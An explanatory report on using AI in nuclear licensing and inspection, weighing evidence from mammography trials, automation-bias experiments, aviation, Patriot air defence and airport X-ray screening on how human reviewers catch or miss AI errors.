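One argument for using AI in licensing is that applications now take so much money and labour. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American company NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application for a reactor design. Part of the problem was that the rules didn't clearly define a "credible" event, and staff can interpret the rules differently. A tool that makes the same comparison for every application could reduce such differences. The need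 will probably grow, since the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Power*.

Dave and colleagues propose that AI agents working for the applicant and the regulator exchange routine questions, while people keep the safety-significant decisions. They project that this would shorten a 42-month review to 15 months and cut its cost by at least half. These estimates come from a model and a pilot, not a real licence review. Dave's slides about the project, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (2026), add that 95% of past exchanges involved no blocking issue. But the regulator may have to study the answer to learn that a question is harmless, so the figure doesn't show that software can pick out the other 5% in advance.

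In the Gordian test, the tool wrote a 208-page draft in a day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people, and identified missing information in the source documents, according to the Department of Energy (2026). An expert then reviewed the draft. The department doesn't report how long the review took or an error rate, so the overall time saved is uncertain.

Reports that AI has sped up NRC reviews need similar care. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) attributes the claim to Sall. However, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits savings of up to eight months to administrative changes, such as running several reviews in parallel. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* shows that the safety review of Hermes 2, a small test plant, took ten months instead of the planned 14.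 The agency finished that review in 2024, a year before it launched SimplifAI.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue against using AI to write nuclear licensing documents in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry. They say AI companies mistake licensing for paperwork, when its purpose is to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. A model might write a convincing safety case containing a subtle error or omission that even an expert reviewer would struggle to notice because of automation bias. Careful checking could then take longer than writing the document without AI. They also warn that hostile actors could tamper with the models, and that companies could gain access to nuclear knowledge useful for weapons. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting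 Process* asks the federal government to prohibit generative AI in this work.

Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on model accuracy is out of date. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model, answering from memory, got fewer than half of the factual questions right. Current models are far more capable, and SimplifAI and Gordian retrieve source documents. Guerra and Khlaaf also compare the test scores with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear safety systems, but the share of questions a model answers correctly does not measure the chance that a safety system will work. They are right that nobody can guarantee a model will never invent answers, and participants at the IAEA's January 2025 workshop made a similar point. Neither argument establishes how often current models make such errors in licensing.

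The Gordian test is more recent and suggests that AI tools still make errors of technical meaning even when they cite their sources. But it used only one document and one expert reviewer, which is too little to estimate a general error rate. Better models would weaken the objection that AI drafts are unreliable, but they would make Stein's concern more serious, because reviewers have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

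The argument about understanding would hold even if AI tools were accurate. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) also argues that a safety case should demonstrate what people understand, and warns that reviewers may mistake fluent text for their own understanding. He wants developers to judge automation partly by whether it improves human understanding. By that standard, a tool that finds every passage about river temperature could be valuable, because it would lead the reviewer to the assumption. A tool that writes the conclusion for the reviewer to sign would be harder to defend, even if the conclusion were correct.

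The benefit of slow review also depends on how agencies use the time AI saves. They could reread the sources for the most important claims. But a 2025 executive order limits NRC reviews of new reactors to 18 months, which gives the agency a strong reason to use the saved time to meet the deadline instead.

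## What have trials in medicine shown about people reviewing AI results?

In a trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers with much less reading, and a person still looked at every image. Experts often do much worse than usual on cases the AI gets wrong, but most of the evidence for this comes from small experiments, so the evidence of benefit is stronger. In nuclear inspection, however, AI screening often saves time because people never open most of the data, and the trial didn't test that approach.

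### One reader or two

Breast screening programmes in Europe normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). One analysis of earlier studies suggested that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The second reading also doubles the work, and many countries are short of radiologists.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that American hospitals adopted an earlier generation of detection software on a large scale. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit.

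A Swedish team therefore tested newer software in a randomised trial called MASAI, between April 2021 and December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. Half the mammograms went to standard double reading. The software gave each mammogram in the other half a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

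The radiologists could see the score from the start. On mammograms scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the team told radiologists to read the image before turning on the marks. The team also told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The AI's score thus determined how much human attention a mammogram received, but a radiologist fully read every one, even those that scored 1. By contrast, when the Joint Research Centre's surveillance software flags 11 of 700 events, nobody has to open the other 689.

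Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, on cancers that appeared between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The numbers of cancers between screenings in the table are calculated from the published rates.

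| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading, found 29% more cancers and raised almost no extra false alarms. This is the best evidence from any field that experts using AI can outperform experts alone on rare findings.

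The result for interval cancers, which are found between screenings, is more modest. These cancers matter because they show what screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. The team wanted to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and they did so, because the rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The difference of about 11 cancers could be chance, so they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

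Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, far more than the drop in interval cancers. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found only after the two-year follow-up, or never. Finding them raises the percentage in the last row of the table whether or not it helps the patient. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

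### What the radiologists added

The first report on MASAI breaks down the results by risk score for about 40,000 women screened with AI. Radiologists found 208 cancers among the 2,875 mammograms that scored 10, and 30 among the 6,351 that scored 8 or 9. They found six among the 30,464 that scored 7 or less.

If nobody had opened the lowest-scoring mammograms, those six cancers, or 2.5% of the 244 found, would have gone undetected. Radiologists would have done about 81% less reading than under double reading, instead of the 44% less they actually did. The six cancers are only those found by single readers who knew that the software had rated the image low-risk, so the count excludes any cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed.

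Radiologists also rejected many of the software's strongest warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the first report, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from this group had cancer. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision, because automatic recall would have produced many more false alarms. This is good evidence from real practice that experts can reject false alarms, but it doesn't show how well they would find something the software had missed.

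Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low score and to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high one. The risk was that radiologists would come to trust low scores too much, and the team warned that proof of safety might itself encourage over-reliance over time. There was no sign of this during the trial. The advantage in cancers found rose from 20% in the first report to 29% in the final count, which Hernström and colleagues think may reflect growing familiarity with the software.

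The trial took place at one Swedish reading centre with one AI product, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Other readers or software might do worse. The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so it can't show which produced the gain.

Other researchers have hidden the AI's result from the radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, a mammogram that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had cleared it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This is closer to blind double reading of ultrasonic data, since the radiologists can't copy the software. Hernström and colleagues report that in this study and a Hungarian one, one radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. MASAI's gain was much larger,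 possibly because its radiologists could see the AI's output. But the studies used different software, so the comparison doesn't show whether hiding the output is better.

### When the AI is wrong

In MASAI, the AI was mostly right about the cancers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

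| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a good product should make. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but weak evidence of how often it does so at work.

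Experts resisted AI errors better in an experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on the experts. Still, a mark on an artery is easier to check than a suggested rating for a whole breast.

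The 2026 study most directly relevant to AI screening, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues), examined how readers handle cancers the software fails to mark. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and then again with it at least six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the software had missed cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

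The drop is about as large as the one among Sandia's online participants when an accurate aid left a letter unmarked. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the tasks are so different, but the drop is still some evidence against the idea that professional skill would prevent the problem.

Part of the drop may instead have come from readers becoming more reluctant to recall anyone. They always worked without AI first and with it second, and the second time they also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged. Eye-tracking does suggest that they searched less when the AI had missed a cancer, since their gaze settled on fewer points per second, but the change was small.

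In this study, readers working without AI correctly cleared a median of only 21% of the healthy cases that the software had flagged. Healthy images that the software mistakes for cancer evidently often mislead experienced readers too, so the two don't provide independent checks.

Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The physicians who received the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

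Reviewers can also fail to use correct advice. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez summarises, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians who used it therefore missed most of the improvement it could have provided, although nobody measured why. A human who must approve every output can reject correct results as well as wrong ones.

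### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's advice makes them less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Clinicians in 13 American states assessed nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, deciding whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. All of them saw AI predictions for some cases. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 also received explanations based on the patient's images and 231 did not.

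The researchers deliberately biased some of the models so that their predictions were systematically wrong. According to Patient Safety Learning (2023), ordinary predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided level, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not reverse this loss. These explanations typically highlight the part of the image that most influenced the model. A clinician may take a highlighted patch of lung as confirmation of the prediction, when it only shows which part of the image led the model to its wrong answer.

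Other results on whether explanations help are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. But explanations did help in an experiment with six breast radiologists, described in the research catalogue Human-AI Coevolution. When the researchers deliberately made the AI give wrong answers, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases, and highlighting the relevant areas roughly halved this rate.

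The experiment with the opposite result had more than 450 participants, so it deserves more weight. However, its clinicians were not image specialists, and a radiologist may be better at recognizing that a highlighted area is harmless. All these explanations also concern findings the model flagged, so they give a reviewer little help with an image in which it flagged nothing.

### Colonoscopy after AI

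Working with AI every day may also change how people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres had introduced AI software that marks adenomas on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

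The researchers compared these unaided examinations in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out the examinations and found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

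The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Sánchez mentions the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, but by widely varying amounts. The doctors found cancer in six patients before they started using AI and eight afterwards, which is too few to show a change.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to its help and searched less hard without it. That seems more plausible than "deskilling", because an experienced doctor is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Doctors who were only searching less hard might recover quickly, but the study did not follow them long enough to find out.

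Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, also suggests in Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that earlier trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may have overstated its benefit. Doctors in the group without AI may have done worse than usual because they used AI at other times. In one of these trials, with 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A six-point decline would reduce a gain of that size but not erase it.

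How well nuclear inspectors perform without AI help matters even if the software never breaks down. An inspector who audits unflagged footage for the software's misses is searching without its help, so any loss of skill or effort weakens the audit.

### What carries over to nuclear inspection

MASAI saved time by removing the second reader from most mammograms. An inspectorate in which one person normally reviews each event couldn't save time this way. Applied to the Joint Research Centre's example, the Swedish rule would mean reviewing each of the 689 unflagged events once and each of the 11 flagged events twice, for a total of 711 reviews instead of 700. Detection might improve, but the trial doesn't support the 98% saving, which depends on not reviewing the 689 unflagged events at all.

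The design suits reactor inspection better where two analysts already read all the ultrasonic data. If the software flags 2% of the data, two analysts could read that part and one could read the rest. This would cut the work by 49%, and a person would still read every signal.

Relevant findings are also much rarer in surveillance than in breast screening. In MASAI, about eight in every 1,000 women screened with AI had a cancer detected at screening or before their next screening. Fewer than one in 10,000 surveillance images is relevant, and nearly all of those show ordinary work. Because people miss rare targets more often, an inspector may do worse than a radiologist of equal skill.

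A larger difference is that hospitals eventually learn about many of their mistakes. Sweden keeps registers of cancer cases, so the MASAI team could identify women who fell ill after a clear result. Radiologists can then re-examine the old images. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes such a review of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme. Radiologists judged that 37 had shown visible signs at screening and 82 had not. Regular reviews of this kind can help a programme distinguish cancers that readers missed from those that were not visible at screening.

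Without such records, a bad tool can stay in use for a long time. Sánchez cites a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then compared its warnings with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how accurate the model was overall.

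Reactor inspectors can make a similar comparison, though with far fewer cases. A missed crack may grow until it leaks or a later inspection finds it, and analysts can then reread the old recordings, as they did at Shearon Harris. Safeguards inspectors almost never learn of a missed diversion. No inspectorate has a set of known misses comparable to the about 175 interval cancers recorded across MASAI's two groups, and even that number was too small to rule out an 18% increase with AI.

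Finally, tumours do not try to evade detection, as a state might. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers, a type that is sometimes hard to see on a mammogram. They found 31, compared with 40 under double reading. The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it affects only the minority of patients who have that type, and the overall gain can still justify using the AI. But a state that discovered a similar weakness in surveillance software could exploit it every time it wanted to hide something.

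## How do aviation, air defence and airport security keep human checks working?

Airlines and airports keep human checks working mainly by exposing people to problems they rarely meet in ordinary work. Pilots practise with faulty automation in simulators, and airport screeners regularly see fake weapons in their X-ray images. The airport method is the best measured, but there is clearer evidence that it can tell good screeners from poor ones than that it makes anyone better. In air defence, American crews with the authority to overrule their system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. They had too little time, training and independent information to use that authority well.

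### A false fire warning in the cockpit

On a modern airliner, computers do much of the flying, while the pilots monitor them, compare instruments and take over when something goes wrong. In the late 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the simulation, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a fire.

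Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said in a questionnaire that they would not do so because of the alert alone. Their choice was defensible, because ignoring a real fire is usually far more dangerous than losing one engine, but they could have checked the other indicators first. When they explained their decisions afterwards, pilots were also likely to remember expected signs that had not been there. An inspector's written reasons could likewise cite, in good faith, evidence that the inspector never saw.

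Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference in this simulation, although accountability had reduced automation bias among students. But pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people already, so this doesn't show that an airline could produce the same effect by instruction.

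Skitka reports in *Automation* that, in the student experiment comparing two-person crews with people working alone, adding the word "Verify" to each of the computer's instructions did not reduce the number of wrong instructions participants followed. Training that told them they must verify did not reduce it either. Only training about automation bias helped, lowering the average number followed from 3.8 of the six wrong instructions to 2.6. A "please verify" message beside every flagged surveillance image would probably achieve little.

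Adding more alerts may not solve the problem either. Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* reviewed 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or the alert didn't help the crew enough. The review shows that a crew can receive a correct warning and still misunderstand it or choose the wrong response. Because it covers only accidents, it leaves out the flights that an alert saved and can't show how often alerts work.

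### Air France 447 and practice without automation

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. A pilot pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died.

In this accident, the crew had to take over suddenly, misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and made the wrong control inputs. Stein warns against reducing the accident to automation bias, because the crew did not follow a computer's wrong advice. It is better evidence that manual skill can be fragile when people seldom need it. An inspectorate would face a milder version of this problem if its screening software failed and staff had to go back to reviewing every image.

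Pilots may not notice that their skill has declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. According to Inside Science, a team led by the psychologist Stephen Casner concluded that pilots' thinking and troubleshooting skills also erode without practice, and recommended that pilots practise them more in flight or in simulators.

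Some airlines now encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to promote manual flying when conditions allow. Since 2019 it has also required American airline pilots to practise full stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed in simulators, the two problems the Air France crew faced. *Safety Behaviours* (2021), guidance from Australia's civil aviation regulator, CASA, calls for training that takes account of the technology's limits as well as its strengths. Accidents like Air France 447 are so rare that it is hard to show whether these measures prevent them.

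In simulator training, the instructor can also make an alert or the autopilot go wrong without telling the crew, who have to find the fault by comparing instruments. Stein concludes from earlier research that experiencing such failures reduces over-reliance more than being told they can happen, but does not eliminate it. The effect may also fade, since a pilot who meets two failures in a simulator session will then see the automation work correctly for months.

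### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at hostile aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how Patriot, in automatic mode, came to kill friendly aircrew. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years when he wrote it.

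The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the traffic is more cluttered and mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army became very confident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers of this approach in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

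During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders responded by leaving units in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that a person could check the target before anything fired.

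This check was in place when the F-18 was shot down. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F-18 instead.

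An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it thought there had been enough evidence to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the officer either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would trigger. The board blamed the nearest person, as in Elish's account of Three Mile Island.

The operators had real authority, but it was hard to use because they had very little time to decide. Their training had emphasised rote drills, and the Army held that they should trust the system without question. Most of what they knew about a target came through the system whose judgement they were supposed to check. Their commander, Major General Michael Vane, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American policy required "positive human control"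 of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it. Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the responsibility on how the armed forces develop and buy software. Hawley similarly complains that the military fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through development, testing and use. The two explanations are compatible, because an operator can't easily make up for a design that offers few chances to intervene. Leaving the decision to a person doesn't guarantee that it will be right either. In the 1988 case of the American warship Vincennes, which *Machine Failing* also covers, a person decided to fire and the crew shot down an Iranian airliner.

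After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war, so the restriction prevented another mistake. But getting permission to intercept a ballistic missile would often have taken too long, and the units were lucky that no more came. The change reduced false alarms but increased the risk of misses.

The Army later added oversight of firing decisions, included cases like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of new software, operators were still making similar errors by 2017, particularly when events did not follow the script. The changes may have helped, but Hawley gives no error rates to show whether they did, and they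 had not solved the problem. He would keep the automation because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners have seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag shows a prohibited item. If they suspect one, staff typically search the bag by hand and test it for traces of explosives, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could go a whole career without seeing one. Rare targets are easier to miss, and a screener who misses one usually gets no feedback.

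Many airports address both problems with threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. If the screener does not react in time, the machine displays a message that the planted image was missed (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). After a correct response, the screener inspects the bag again without the false item. If the screener raises an alarm when the machine has planted nothing, staff search the bag.

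The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors (quoted in Schwaninger and Wales, *One Year Later*).

A laboratory simulation of video surveillance supports the claim that more frequent targets keep people alert. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and still missed 25% when threats were more frequent. Wolfe's experiments suggest that frequent targets can also increase false alarms.

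In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the largest published test of the airport method, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether screeners' scores reflect how well they find real prohibited items. They compared scores from about 1.2 million planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing. For a screener with the average 79% chance of finding the item, that means an increase to about 85%.

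But the scores were higher than the covert-test results, so a screener who finds 90% of planted images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. The study also had no comparison group working without planted images, so it doesn't show how much planted images improve detection. The machines had no automated explosives detection, so screeners searched every image unaided, and the results can't show whether planted threats would counteract reliance on software.

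Judging one screener fairly takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and the average screener saw 345 in six months.

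As scores rose, the test became less able to distinguish the best screeners from the rest, because the average screener was already finding more than 90% of the planted images. In the last half-year, each screener would have had to see 324 images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% saw fewer. Scores may have risen because screeners got better at finding threats or because they learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easy images.

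Unrealistic images are another weakness. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. Their scores also affect their jobs, because under EU rules a screener who scores too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

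The feedback can mislead screeners. A screener who meets threats only as planted images may relax when told that the machine planted nothing, although that is when the suspicious object could be real. Covert tests help prevent this by exposing screeners to real items. They also test the staff who search bags and passengers, which planted images can't do.

Airports in the EU also limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, a rule that *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* examines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports that under a high workload, screeners' detection of planted images started to fall after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2%, but detection then fell faster.

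### Where nuclear inspection stands

The table compares these jobs with nuclear inspection on the four conditions that most affect whether a human check can work.

| Field | Time to decide | Feedback on misses | Independent evidence | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cockpit | Seconds to minutes | Rare in flight, regular in simulators | Other instruments, unless they share a faulty sensor | An unnecessary engine shutdown or diversion |
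| Patriot | Often seconds | Very rare outside exercises | Little beyond the system's own radar picture | The death of a friendly crew |
| Airport X-ray | Seconds | Immediate for planted images | A hand search and a test for explosives | Usually a short delay |
| Safeguards surveillance | Hours to weeks | Almost none | Seals, radiation monitors, records and measurements | Usually questions and another measurement |
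| Reactor ultrasonics | Minutes to hours per component, under outage pressure | Qualification tests, and sometimes a leak years later | Another analyst or another inspection method | More examination, a longer outage or a needless repair |

Unlike Patriot crews, safeguards reviewers have time to consult other evidence, and much of it doesn't come from the software they are checking. But the pilots in the fire simulation had five independent indicators and still acted on the alert, so having other evidence available is not enough if nobody routinely checks it.

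A false alarm in safeguards also does little harm at first, as at an airport. Querying a harmless cask movement is far less serious than firing a Patriot missile at a friendly aircraft. The harm rises steeply only if the agency makes a formal accusation, and by then people have had many chances to correct the error. Reactor inspectors have less freedom to raise false alarms, because each doubtful signal can keep a plant shut for longer.

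Safeguards compares worst with the other fields on feedback. Pilots can experience failures in a simulator, screeners can see planted threats during ordinary work, and ultrasonic analysts can look for flaws in test blocks. Planted events would also give surveillance reviewers some feedback, but slowly. At the European airport, about one bag in 34 contained a planted threat. At that rate, the 700 events in the Joint Research Centre's example would give a reviewer about 20 planted events in six months. The reviewer would need two and a half years to reach the 100 that airports need for even a rough assessment of one person.

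## How should human review be designed so that it catches errors?

Reviewers are most likely to catch the software's errors if they search some of the data it left out, make their own judgement before seeing its answer, and learn afterwards what they missed. The evidence for such measures ranges from a large airport dataset to little more than argument, and every measure has drawbacks.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
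|---|---|---|---|
| Flag more events | Misses by the software | Experiments in which people rejected false flags more easily than they noticed misses | More false alarms, which people may start to ignore |
| Audit random unflagged data | Misses that nobody would otherwise see | Sampling arithmetic | Part of the time saved |
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Deference to wrong answers | Experiments with mixed results | Less use of correct advice |
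| Plant test events and give feedback | Careless search, and ignorance of one's own misses | Strong for measuring people, weak for improving them | Making realistic events and keeping them out of official records |
| Blind double reading | One person's misses and wrong dismissals | Long use in breast screening | A second reader, and time to settle disagreements |
| Regular work without AI | Loss of skill or effort | Indirect | Slower work |
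| Named responsibility | Each person assuming that another has checked | Helped students, but not pilots | Defensive decisions |
| Records of disagreements and planted errors caught | Over-reliance that grows unnoticed | Mostly proposals | Surveillance of staff |

### More flags, and a sample of the rest

The simplest way to reduce misses is to lower the score at which the software flags an event, as Sandia's researchers recommend. Gastelum and colleagues expect analysts to resolve many of the extra false alarms through ordinary office routines. An analyst who doubts a flag will usually ask a colleague, and the colleague's answer also helps the analyst learn.

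In the Joint Research Centre's example, the software flagged 11 of 700 events. Suppose a lower threshold raised that to 40. The 29 extra events would have the next-highest scores, so they would be more likely to include a missed cask than 29 events picked at random. But an event showing a grey drum that the model had scored at 0.02 would stay unflagged. A random audit of unflagged events gives that event the same chance of selection as any other, so it can expose mistakes that a small change in threshold would not.

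Too many flags can make people stop responding to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million reminders that software had shown to 112 primary care clinicians in New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the result. If a crane triggers flags every morning, an inspectorate could reduce repetition by grouping them on one screen. Suppressing them would be riskier, because someone diverting nuclear material could then hide behind the crane.

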